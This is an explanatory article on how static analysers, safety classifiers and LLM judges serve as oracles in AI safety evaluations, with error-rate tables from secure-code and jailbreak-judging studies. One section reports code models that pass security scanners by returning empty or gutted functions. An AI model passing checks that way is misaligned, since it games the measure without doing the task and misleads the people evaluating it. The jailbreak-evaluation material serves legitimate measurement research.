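# Automated analysers as ground truth in AI safety evaluations

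## How an automated tool comes to decide what counts as safe

An AI safety evaluation measures how often an AI system produces something it should not, such as code with a security hole or instructions for a crime. Researchers send the system a set of prompts, sort the outputs into safe and unsafe, and report the percentage that are unsafe. Sorting takes the most labour because one experiment can yield thousands of outputs. Human review is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a tool that scans code for flaws or a model that grades text. Papers on code security use the term *oracle* for whatever does the sorting.

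Oracles make mistakes, and their wrong verdicts count towards the percentage as much as their correct ones. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety metrics can improve while the properties they are meant to measure remain uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on making AI-written code secure, argues that the credibility of every reported gain depends on the oracle that scored it.

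### One evaluation, from prompt to percentage

*Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025) tests whether changing the wording of a prompt leads a model to write more secure code. It uses 202 Python tasks from two public datasets. Each task encourages one particular flaw, which has a number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software flaw. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, where text that a user types runs as a database command.

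The researchers sent every task to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, ten times in its plain form and ten times with an opening sentence that cast the model as a very security-aware developer. This produced 2,020 programs for each wording. A script extracted the Python code from each reply and asked GPT-4o again if the code would not parse. Two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, then checked each program, which counted as vulnerable if both reported the flaw that its task targeted. By this measure, 150 programs (7.43%) were vulnerable with the plain prompt and 66 (3.27%) with the added sentence, a fall of 56%.

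The numbers up to this point describe what two scanners flagged. In the abstract, the added sentence "can reduce the occurrence of security vulnerabilities by up to 56%". This wording treats the flags as vulnerabilities and so starts to present the scanners' verdict as fact.

Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that relying on scanners means "inheriting their limitations". They say they had too much code to inspect by hand, and that readers should take the results as a comparison, not an absolute measure of security. They justify the comparison with earlier work by the creators of one of the datasets, who had searched code from two models both by hand and with scanners. The scanners found far fewer flaws than the people did, but the gap between the two models stayed in proportion. This is weak support for a comparison between two prompts, because a model that tries to look security-aware may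 write code in a different style, and Bruni and colleagues warn that generated code might get past the scanners with the flaw still in it.

*SOSecure* (2025) uses CodeQL "to determine the presence or absence of vulnerabilities". *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) also uses CodeQL, but calls the resulting score a proxy and adds a manual inspection of 40 outputs. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine studies of secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight relied on tools like CodeQL, and four of those eight included no human inspection.

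### Three kinds of oracle

Semgrep and CodeQL are *static analysers*, programs that search source code for security flaws without running it, also called static application security testing (SAST) tools. According to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, CodeQL turns the code into a database and runs queries against it to highlight potential issues, which then go to code review and triage. In ordinary use, a developer decides whether each alert matters, but an evaluation usually counts the alerts without this review. Static analysers are attractive because of their scale, and OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from a software security non-profit, lists the ability to run repeatedly on large amounts of software as their main strength. It also lists high numbers of false positives among their weaknesses and warns that they can automatically find only a small share of security flaws.

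Harmful prose has no syntax to search for, so evaluations of chatbots use language models instead. A *safety classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. It needs little enough computing power to run on every answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) names Llama Guard and WildGuard as examples. An *LLM judge* is a general language model that receives the answer with written instructions for grading it. Researchers like judges because they can change the criterion by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) used a judge to decide whether a model's replies would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

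Evaluations with classifiers and judges often report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the oracle finds that an attack drew a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate two things that this rate runs together: the judge's verdict, and the criterion that the judge stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a stated policy. Researchers want to draw conclusions about the criterion and generally observe only the verdict. (Confusingly, Chouldechova and colleagues use the word "oracle" for the true criterion, the opposite of its meaning in the papers on code.)

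Measuring how often an oracle errs requires comparing it with a more trustworthy check, called the *reference*. The reference can be an attack script that exploits the flaw, a test, or human reviewers' labels. Medical researchers used to call the equivalent check for diagnostic tests a "gold standard", but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that many now prefer "reference standard" because the gold standard can also be wrong.

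### Counting the errors

Firouzi and Ghafari made such a comparison on code from the experiment of Bruni and colleagues. They took 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written and then revised after criticising its own work. One trained reviewer read all of them, a second read 108, and both looked only for the flaw that each task targeted. The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. Semgrep flagged 40%. Scaled to 100 programs, the published rates give this table:

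| | Unsafe, by the reviewers | Safe, by the reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep flags it | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Semgrep passes it | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Semgrep and the reviewers agree on 63 programs, 21 unsafe and 42 safe. (Firouzi and Ghafari give 65% for this agreement, which does not quite match their other figures.) The 19 programs that Semgrep judged unsafe but the reviewers found safe (top row) are false positives, and the 18 that Semgrep judged safe but the reviewers found unsafe (the row below) are false negatives. "Positive" here means "judged unsafe". Many safety papers instead report the share of outputs that pass, so readers have to convert those figures before comparing them.

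The quantities that matter for judging an oracle all come from the same four cells:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value for Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, *θ* | share of outputs that are unsafe | 39 of 100, or 39% |
| Observed rate, *p* | share of outputs that the oracle flags | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Sensitivity or recall, *s* | share of unsafe outputs that the oracle flags | 21 of 39, or 54% |
| False-positive rate, *f* | share of safe outputs that the oracle flags | 19 of 61, or 31% |
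| Precision | share of flagged outputs that are unsafe | 21 of 40, or 53% |
| Youden's *J* | *s* − *f* | 0.54 − 0.31 = 0.23 |

Medical papers often report *specificity*, the share of safe cases that the test passes, instead of the false-positive rate. Specificity is 1 − *f*, which is 69% here. Youden's *J* dates from 1950, and *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as a minimum check on any diagnostic test. A perfect oracle has a *J* of 1. An oracle that flags safe and unsafe outputs at the same rate has a *J* of 0, and its verdicts carry no information about safety.

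CodeQL flagged only 20 in 100 of the same programs: about 13 that the reviewers also found unsafe, and 7 that they did not. Its sensitivity (about a third) and false-positive rate (11%) are both lower than Semgrep's, and these differences nearly cancel in *J*, which comes to 0.22. A research team using Semgrep would therefore report that 40% of this code is vulnerable and a team using CodeQL would report 20%, even though the two tools are almost equally good at telling unsafe code from safe.

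Bruni and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable only if both scanners flagged it. In the re-check, requiring agreement raised precision to 76% but caught only 30% of the programs that the reviewers found vulnerable. The reviewers' figure of 39% is not directly comparable with the original experiment's 7.43% and 3.27%, because the re-check covers fewer tasks and counts flags by a different rule. Even so, a sensitivity that low means that a lot of unsafe code is missed.

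### Why precision and recall are not enough

Papers that check their oracle tend to report its precision and recall. Precision depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Suppose Semgrep scans another batch of 100 programs, of which 13 are unsafe, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. It flags 7 of the 13 unsafe programs and 27 of the 87 safe ones, so its precision falls from 53% to 21% (7 of 34).

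The difference can be much larger. Silveira and colleagues give the example of an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. A positive result is correct 95.2% of the time in a group where 23.1% of people carry the virus, but 13.7% of the time in a general population where 0.24% do.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate need not change with the proportion of unsafe outputs, because sensitivity is measured only on the unsafe outputs and the false-positive rate only on the safe ones. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, treat both as stable properties of a test, but note that characteristics of the population can shift them in practice. Both rates stay stable only if the unsafe outputs in a new batch are about as hard to spot as the old ones, and the safe outputs are about as likely to raise a false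 alarm.

A reader also cannot work out the false-positive rate from precision and recall alone. In the Semgrep table, recall uses the 21 and the 18, and precision uses the 21 and the 19. Neither uses the 42 safe programs that Semgrep passed. If Semgrep had passed only 4 safe programs, recall and precision would be the same, but it would have flagged 19 of 23 safe programs, a false-positive rate of 83%. *J* would then be −0.29, meaning that Semgrep would flag safe code more often than unsafe code. To recover *f*, a reader also needs the share of checked outputs that were unsafe, and papers do not always give it. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, report a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for their detector of insecure code, but not this share.

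An analyser can have both high precision and a high false-positive rate. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compared static analysis with working exploits on 28,984 generated programs. Precision was 87%, yet the analysis flagged 27% of the programs that withstood the exploit, though some of those may have had real flaws that the exploit did not trigger. The published rates imply that the exploits broke about three-quarters of all the programs. Because so few programs withstood them, false alarms made up a small share of the flags even though they were frequent among those programs.

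### Equal totals, different programs

Of 100 programs, Semgrep flagged 40 as vulnerable and human reviewers flagged 39, but both flagged only 21 of the same programs and they disagreed on 37. A paper that published only the totals would make Semgrep look nearly perfect. Comparing two automated tools by their totals has the same problem, because two tools that each flag 40 programs in 100 could flag the same 40 or have none in common.

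The totals match here because 18 misses happen to offset 19 false alarms, and that balance can shift when the true rate changes. If a new prompting method had produced the earlier batch with 13 unsafe programs, it would have cut unsafe code by two-thirds, from 39 programs in 100 to 13, but Semgrep's count would have fallen only from 40 to 34.

An automated judge can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the time on both. Because the judge errs differently on the two systems, the measured attack success rate averages 46% for one and 60% for the other.

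When a paper reports that a method made a model safer, some of the change could come from the oracle. In the experiment by Bruni and colleagues, the number of flagged programs fell by 84. Some of that drop may come from code that became secure, and some from code that kept its flaw but no longer matched what the scanners look for.

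## What static analysers get wrong in code written by language models

An analyser such as CodeQL parses the code, traces how data moves through it, and applies rules that each describe one type of flaw. A program passes if no rule matches. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, give an example in which all three steps work. They asked seven AI tools to write a web page that takes a name from the visitor's request and sends back the image file with that name. The code from Google's Gemini put the name into a file path and sent whatever file was there. This flaw, called path traversal (CWE-22), means that a visitor who asks for "../../etc/passwd", where each ".." moves up one folder, could receive a system file instead of a picture.

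Security researchers call the visitor's request a *source*, a place where untrusted data enters the program. The function that sends the file is a *sink*, an operation that becomes dangerous if untrusted data reaches it. CodeQL's rule looks for a route from a source to a sink with no adequate check, and it flagged one in Gemini's program. IBM's watsonx wrote the same page with a library function that blocks access to files outside the image folder, and CodeQL did not flag that version.

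### How each step can fail

Language models sometimes produce fragments or code with syntax errors, which an analyser may be unable to parse, so researchers have to decide how to handle them. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* removes programs that do not compile, along with exact duplicates, before it calculates the share that CodeQL passes. The score covers only the remaining programs, so a method that makes a model produce more broken code also changes which programs are scored.

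An analyser cannot trace untrusted data if it does not recognise where the data enters the program. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) describe one such case in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (published as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*). The task asked for a function to run a backup script and log the start and end times. The model wrote a function that takes the script's name as an argument and passes it to the command line. Dai and colleagues class this as command injection (CWE-78) because the function runs any script it receives without checking for malicious commands. CodeQL reported nothing with either its default rules or GitHub's extended set.

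Dai and colleagues attribute the miss to incomplete rules. A likely explanation is that the script's name arrives as an ordinary function argument, and nothing in the program shows whether it comes from an administrator or a stranger on the internet. An analyser that treats only inputs such as web requests as untrusted therefore has no untrusted data to trace. This problem is likely in evaluations because they often have models write single functions, without the application that would supply the data. Treating every argument as untrusted would catch this case but also flag many functions that only receive trusted values.

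It is also debatable whether this program is vulnerable. The task was to run the script provided, so any correct program has to run it. Whether that is dangerous depends on who can call the function, and neither CodeQL nor a human reviewer can tell that from the code.

The third step fails most simply when there is no rule. Morkonda and colleagues looked for 12 CWEs in 567 programs. CodeQL, which calls its rules queries, had no query for three of the CWEs and found no instances of another three. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for these six instead, and it reported 436 of the study's 995 vulnerabilities. Some of these may be false alarms, but an evaluation that used CodeQL alone would have recorded zero for all six. One of the six was missing authentication (CWE-306), where a program lets people do something sensitive without logging in. This flaw is hard to describe as a route from source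 to sink because the problem is missing code.

Even with a suitable rule, an analyser can miss a flaw that depends on how the program behaves when it runs. Firouzi and Ghafari show a program that redirects visitors to another page and uses a text pattern to restrict the destination to example.com. The address "https://example.com@evil.com" may pass this check, but a browser treats "example.com" as a user name and goes to evil.com. The static tools raised no alert. Detecting that a check exists is much easier for a rule than establishing that the check works against every input.

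False alarms often come from the same lack of detail about actual values. In a simplified example from the model-editing study, a C program writes a random number between 0 and 1, to two decimal places, into a space that holds 100 characters. CodeQL warned of an overflow, though the text never exceeds four characters. The study also gives an example of a bug that was missed, in which a program requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded, which works until the computer runs out of memory.

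Other alerts are right or wrong depending on where the code will run. Morkonda and colleagues most often found exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200), and 69% of those cases were web applications with debug mode switched on. Debug mode is useful on a developer's machine but dangerous on a public server, where it can let an attacker run code. By the published counts, this setting accounts for about a quarter of all vulnerabilities in the study.

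The choice of which rules to include can also change how the tested systems rank. Watsonx has the second-fewest vulnerabilities of the seven tools (120) when CWE-200 is included, but the most (103) when it is excluded. Excluding it also drops Claude 3 from first place to fourth.

### CyberSecEval's detector

Some analysers are designed to flag risky coding practices whether or not an attacker could exploit them. An influential example is the Insecure Code Detector, which Bhatt and colleagues built in 2023 for CyberSecEval, Meta's benchmark of security risks in language models. It has 189 rules covering 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. Some rules are text patterns, and others run in Semgrep or in weggli, a search tool for C and C++. The detector can handle incomplete code, which makes it suitable for the output of language models. It is meant to find insecure practices "rather than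 to identify specific vulnerabilities", so a model can be penalised for using a risky function even when the function's input is harmless.

To check the detector, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand. The detector had 96% precision and 79% recall, which they considered good enough to measure a model's overall tendency to write insecure code. The sample for each language is small, probably with only 15 to 20 insecure examples, since models produced insecure code in about 30% of tests.

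Bhatt and colleagues also used the detector to help create the test prompts. They ran it over open-source code and, for each place where a rule matched, gave models the preceding ten lines to continue. A second set of prompts described the same code in words. The prompts therefore lead models towards flaws that the rules already cover, and the detector's recall may well be lower on code from other prompts.

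The same design complicates one of the benchmark's main findings, that models with better coding skills write less secure code. Bhatt and colleagues measured coding skill by how closely a model's output resembled the original code, which they had selected because it contained an insecure practice. A model that reproduces the original will therefore tend to score well on skill and badly on security.

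Researchers still use the detector in 2026. In *Improving Secure Code Generation with Category-Aware Agentic Retrieval*, Abazar, De Carli and Tan (2026) test a method that adds short security advice to the prompt. They chose CyberSecEval as their main benchmark, partly because the leading earlier method had used it. They warn that tools of this kind do not determine whether a flaw is reachable or exploitable, and that they cover only the weaknesses their rules describe.

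Abazar and colleagues also ran the method on a second benchmark, CodeGuard+, which uses CodeQL. The table shows the relative increase in the share of programs that passed the analyser:

| Model | CyberSecEval's detector | CodeQL on CodeGuard+ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 17.5% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| CodeLlama | 24.5% | 28.2% |

The two benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their analysers, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the analysers. It does show that a 25% gain under one oracle does not guarantee any gain under another.

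### CodeQL and Semgrep against human reviewers

Of the nine studies that Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed, five used CodeQL together with Bandit, an analyser for Python. Three used SonarQube, a general tool for code quality, one relied on people alone, and none used Semgrep.

In studies that added human inspection, it did not always address both false alarms and missed flaws. Tony and colleagues reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false ones, which lowers the false-positive rate but does not catch flaws that produced no warning. Gong and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL, Bandit or a reviewer flagged it, which catches more flaws but keeps every false alarm. Firouzi and Ghafari found that the studies gave little information about how often people and tools disagreed.

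Their own check, described in the previous section, fills that gap for CodeQL and Semgrep. It covered 108 Python tasks, with ten attempts at each. The two reviewers agreed closely on the programs they both read (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.94). Measured against the reviewers' labels, CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67.

CodeQL's false-positive rate of 11% follows from its recall (34%), its precision (67%) and the share of programs that are vulnerable (39%). Of every 1,000 programs, 390 are vulnerable, and CodeQL flags 34% of those, or about 133. Those 133 make up 67% of its flags, so it flags about 198 programs in total. The other 65 flagged programs are among the 610 safe ones, so *f* is about 0.11 and *J* is 0.34 − 0.11, or 0.23.

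The paper also reports that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on 61% of programs, but the recall and precision imply 68%, with 133 vulnerable programs and 545 safe ones classified correctly. The recall and precision are the better basis for calculation because they fit the paper's statement that CodeQL flagged 20% of the programs. The difference matters because a tool that flagged nothing would also agree with the reviewers 61% of the time, since 61% of the programs are safe.

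Firouzi and Ghafari also give recall and precision for the programs that both tools flagged. This is enough to work out what happens if a flag from either tool counts:

| | CodeQL | Semgrep | Both flag it | Either flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, *s* | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| False-positive rate, *f* | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Youden's *J* | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

(The values of *J* for single tools differ by 0.01 from those in the previous section, which came from whole programs out of 100.)

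Adding a second analyser helps little. Semgrep catches almost nine-tenths of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL catches, so CodeQL adds only four percentage points to Semgrep's sensitivity. Together they miss 42% of the vulnerable programs, compared with about 30% if their misses were independent. Counting a program as vulnerable when either analyser flags it, rather than only when both do, reduces misses but raises more false alarms, and *J* hardly changes.

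Some of these false alarms may be correct alerts about other flaws. Both tools often reported flaws other than the one a task targeted, and nobody checked those reports. Depending on how the paper counted them, the actual false-positive rates could be lower than the table suggests. The misses are stronger evidence because reviewers had found the flaws that the tools missed.

### Three analysers on the same programs

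Dai and colleagues compared analysers on a larger scale. They tested four published methods for making models write safer code on several models, using two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain the model on pairs of vulnerable and secure code. The CodeGuard+ method, which shares its name with the benchmark, steers the model's choice of words as it writes. PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to a scanner's findings. Most earlier work had judged such methods with CodeQL alone, so Dai and colleagues added Bandit and a third analyser, Bearer.

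CodeQL passed nearly 100% of the programs from every model, with or without a safety method. Bearer passed around 65% of the programs from Qwen2.5-Coder, and Bandit passed around 75%. An analyser that passes 99% of a model's ordinary output can measure almost no improvement from a safety method.

Whether a method appeared to work also depended on the analyser. When PromSec was applied to GPT-4o on the first set of tasks, the share of programs that passed stayed at 99.0% under CodeQL, rose from 64.0% to 68.6% under Bearer, and fell from 74.8% to 74.5% under Bandit. On the second set, PromSec made code from two other models less secure according to Bearer, but more secure according to Bandit. Bandit's results carry less weight because PromSec uses tools such as Bandit to find the flaws it tries to remove.

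A low pass rate does not make Bearer the more accurate tool. In one set of results, 200 of its findings concerned weak or broken cryptography (CWE-327), but an algorithm too weak for passwords may be harmless when used to spot duplicate files.

To see which tools were right, Dai and colleagues inspected a random sample of programs by hand. The programs came from the model Mistral after treatment with SVEN. The researchers also asked two general language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B, to look for flaws. The paper gives the sample size as 44, but the results for each tool add up to 42, with 21 vulnerable programs and 21 safe ones:

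| Tool | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged | *s* | *f* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Every value of *J* is close to zero, though for different reasons. The analysers missed between 12 and 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. The language models caught nearly all of them by flagging nearly every program, and Llama's verdicts did not help distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones. Qwen reported that one program, which did not keep a log, leaked secrets through its log.

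The sample is too small to rank the tools. The margin of error on Bearer's *J* is about 0.29 in either direction, so the interval includes both zero and the values from Firouzi and Ghafari's check. A safer conclusion is that, on this code, the analysers missed most flaws and the language models raised far too many alarms.

### Programs that pass because they do nothing

Dai and colleagues also found that an empty function counts as secure because it has no vulnerabilities, a problem that a more accurate analyser would not solve. They asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a function that creates files containing random numbers. Its first program passed every functional test but had path traversal flaws in three places. With CodeGuard+ switched on, the model returned only the import statements and the function's opening line.

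This was common. On the first set of tasks, DeepSeek-Coder had written 146 programs that worked but were insecure, according to the percentages in the paper. The researchers looked at those that became "secure" and stopped working after each method was applied, and sorted them by cause:

| Method | Programs that became "secure" but stopped working | Share with the vulnerable code simply removed |
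|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

Most of the rest were incomplete, irrelevant to the task or nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. Only about eight of the 183 programs still had a flaw that the analysers had missed, so the analysers were right in the large majority of cases. Researchers go wrong when they then take a rise in the share of secure programs as evidence that the model has learned to write the same software more safely. A model can also raise that share by deleting code, even if the oracle has a *J* of 1.

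PromSec raised the share of GPT-3.5's programs that passed Bearer from 64% to 73%, and the share that passed Bandit from 75% to 85%. But functional tests on the same programs showed that the share that passed all three analysers and also did what the task asked fell from 32% to 24%. Many earlier evaluations could not have detected this drop, because they measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another.

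### The case for analysers

The main argument for static analysis is still that it can check large numbers of programs. The settings in the model-editing study call for 25 attempts at each of 24 prompts, at three levels of randomness and with ten random seeds, or 18,000 programs for every version of every model. Static analysis is also repeatable, since another team running the same version of the analyser on the same programs should get the same results.

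Errors in rules can also be corrected once and for all. The creators of the benchmark behind that study inspected its queries by hand and reported one false positive and one false negative to the CodeQL team, which fixed both. (Such fixes also mean that scores from different versions of an analyser may not be comparable.)

Analysers seem to do much better with queries tailored to the tasks. The model-editing study used 41 CodeQL queries, 12 of them written for particular test scenarios. Its prompts also supplied package declarations, variable definitions and function signatures, which give an analyser more information than a bare request for a function. The researchers checked 40 outputs by hand and disagreed with CodeQL on only three, of which one was a false alarm and two were misses. The paper reports a precision of 95% and a recall of 90.5%. CodeQL's recall was 34% in Firouzi and Ghafari's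 check and 10% in Dai and colleagues', so a single error rate for the tool makes little sense.

The recall of 90.5% is probably too high, though, because CodeQL had flagged half of the 40 sampled programs but flagged only about 30% of the original models' programs on these tasks in the full experiment. It missed flaws in two of the 20 passed programs, or 10%. At the sample's error rates, CodeQL would correctly flag 285 of 1,000 programs in the full experiment and miss 70 flawed ones, for a recall of about 80%. If a safety method cut the flags to 10% of programs and the same share of passed programs contained a flaw, recall would be only about 51%.

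Even 80% would be a large improvement on the other two checks, and the false-positive rate under the same assumptions is only about 2%. But two misses in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* bases its conclusions on differences between methods, not on absolute scores, much as Bruni and colleagues did. It also repeats its main comparison on the CodeGuard+ benchmark, where a program must pass both CodeQL and SonarQube. The study's own method raised the average share of secure programs there from 59% to 64%, so the gain does not depend on CodeQL alone. The hand check supports the comparison less, because the paper does not report how many of the 40 outputs came from the original models and not the modified ones. Even with that breakdown, three errors would be too few to show whether CodeQL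 is equally accurate on both.

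## What classifiers and LLM judges get wrong when they grade answers

"Harmful" is much vaguer than a CodeQL rule, which describes one flaw that a reviewer can check for. It can mean that a chatbot agreed to help with a crime, that it gave real information, or that the information would work. Automated graders use different meanings, so two can disagree about an answer even when each applies its own criterion correctly.

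### From an answer to a verdict

A safety classifier receives the request and the answer in a fixed template, which typically asks whether the answer is an example of the harmful behaviour. The classifier is itself a language model, so it gives every possible next word a probability, and the software compares "Yes" with "No". Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, calculates the probability of harm as

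*p*(harm) = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

and the answer counts as harmful if "Yes" is the likelier word. One widely used classifier comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Its developers trained it from Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta.

An LLM judge can answer the same question, but it takes its criterion from written instructions, called a rubric. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compares the HarmBench classifier with five judges that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training) has succeeded. The five have quite different rubrics:

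- JailbreakBench asks for a single overall verdict.
- JailbreakRadar requires an answer to add something to the prompt, to stay on topic, and to give some of the requested information or at least show willingness.
- StrongREJECT gives refusals a score of zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are.
- JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
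- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the answer and judges only those.

StrongREJECT and JADES produce a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose the score at which an attack counts as successful. JADES uses 0.25.

Small changes in wording can also change a judge's verdict. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gave one judge model three equivalent versions of a rubric. Agreement between versions averaged a kappa of 0.75, which is good, but some verdicts still depended on the phrasing. Gao found that harmless wording around an answer can change the verdict even when the harmful part stays the same.

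### What counts as harmful

Many answers comply only in part. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy et al., 2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell if an answer respects the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Annotators had marked 711 answers as partially aligned, for example because they affirmed a right and then supported a policy that undermines it. The judges could answer only "aligned" or "misaligned". Given the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of these answers misaligned, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55%, Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, and Fanar, a model from Qatar, 9%.

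GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Grok did well on the clear cases. According to the published counts, they caught 79% to 90% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 7% to 11% of the aligned ones. These rates exclude the 711 borderline answers. An evaluation that has to grade every answer must include borderline ones, so its judge will probably be less reliable than the rates suggest.

A chatbot may also comply eagerly but produce something useless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers counted an answer as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if the code would not run or the instructions would fail. StrongREJECT is designed to exclude answers that sound compliant but contain little useful information. An eager, vague answer can therefore count as a successful attack under the first standard and a failed one under the second.

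Other disputes come from the safety policy. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that accurately translated a French sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures. The paper's policy treats a faithful translation of harmful content as harmful, so the correct label was "unsafe". One classifier labelled the answer unsafe and another labelled it safe. Under a policy that allows translation, the second classifier would be correct and the first would be wrong.

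Some classifiers have a label between safe and unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, can label an answer "controversial", and researchers then have to decide how to count it. Yang and colleagues scored the same set of labels both ways. Counting controversial answers as safe gave a sensitivity of 45% and a false-positive rate of 7%, while counting them as unsafe raised these rates to 60% and 15%.

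### Error rates against human labels

Gao tested the HarmBench classifier and three small LLM judges on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. The published precision and recall imply that 270 answers were harmful and 326 harmless, which is enough to work out the false-positive rates:

| Oracle | Sensitivity, *s* | False-positive rate, *f* | Precision | Youden's *J* | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
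| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 84% | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 81% | 0.52 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 94% | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 89% | 0.05 | 3% |

Human labellers judged 45% of the answers harmful. A paper on these answers could have reported an attack success rate from 3% to 53%, depending on which automated grader it used. Qwen2.5-7B has the best precision of the four but misses five out of six harmful answers.

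These figures overstate the HarmBench classifier's performance, because its developers assembled the 596 answers to validate it. They may also understate how well the judges can perform, since Gao did not tune the judges' instructions. An LLM judge did much better in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), where its agreement with a human annotator on whether answers were unsafe had a kappa of 0.86, based on 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two.

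Mu's comparison from September 2026 uses a stronger judge model. All five judges ran on the same 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, modified so that it wouldn't refuse to read harmful text. Differences between the judges therefore come mainly from their rubrics and procedures. The human-labelled answers came from two existing datasets, JailbreakQR (400 answers, including some refusals) and JailMeter-Eva (330 answers, with refusals removed).

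JADES was the most accurate on both datasets, with 92% on JailbreakQR and 95% on JailMeter-Eva. The published rates for JailMeter-Eva, where 73 attacks had succeeded and 257 had failed, convert into these counts:

| Judge | Successes caught, of 73 | Failures flagged, of 257 | *s* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 92% | 4% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 89% | 6% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 75% | 12% |

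JailbreakBench's accuracy was 85.5%, but a grader that flagged nothing would have scored 78%. Only 65% of the attacks JailbreakBench called successful had succeeded.

Mu suggests that structured procedures work better than a single overall verdict, and the results fit that explanation. They call for some caution because the same team created JADES and JailbreakQR, so the judge and the dataset may share assumptions about what a successful attack is. JADES's lead is more convincing because it also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which the team behind a competing judge built. Both datasets are small and in English only, and most of their answers come from older models such as GPT-4o mini.

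The results are much worse on harder material. Yang and colleagues ran seven safety classifiers on 35,508 Chinese answers to harmful requests that they had disguised in various ways. By their reference labels, about 20% of the answers with a definite label were unsafe. The last column below combines that share with each classifier's error rates:

| Classifier | *s* | *f* | *J* | Share it would flag |
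|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 0.20 | 7% |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 0.20 | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 0.35 | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard ("controversial" = safe) | 45% | 7% | 0.39 | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 0.39 | 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 0.51 | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | −0.25 | 64% |

Six of the seven missed more than half of the unsafe answers, at least when "controversial" counts as safe. PolyGuard flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones. YuFeng-XGuard's overall rate of unsafe answers would be close to the true 20%, but only because its many misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, as Semgrep's did on code.

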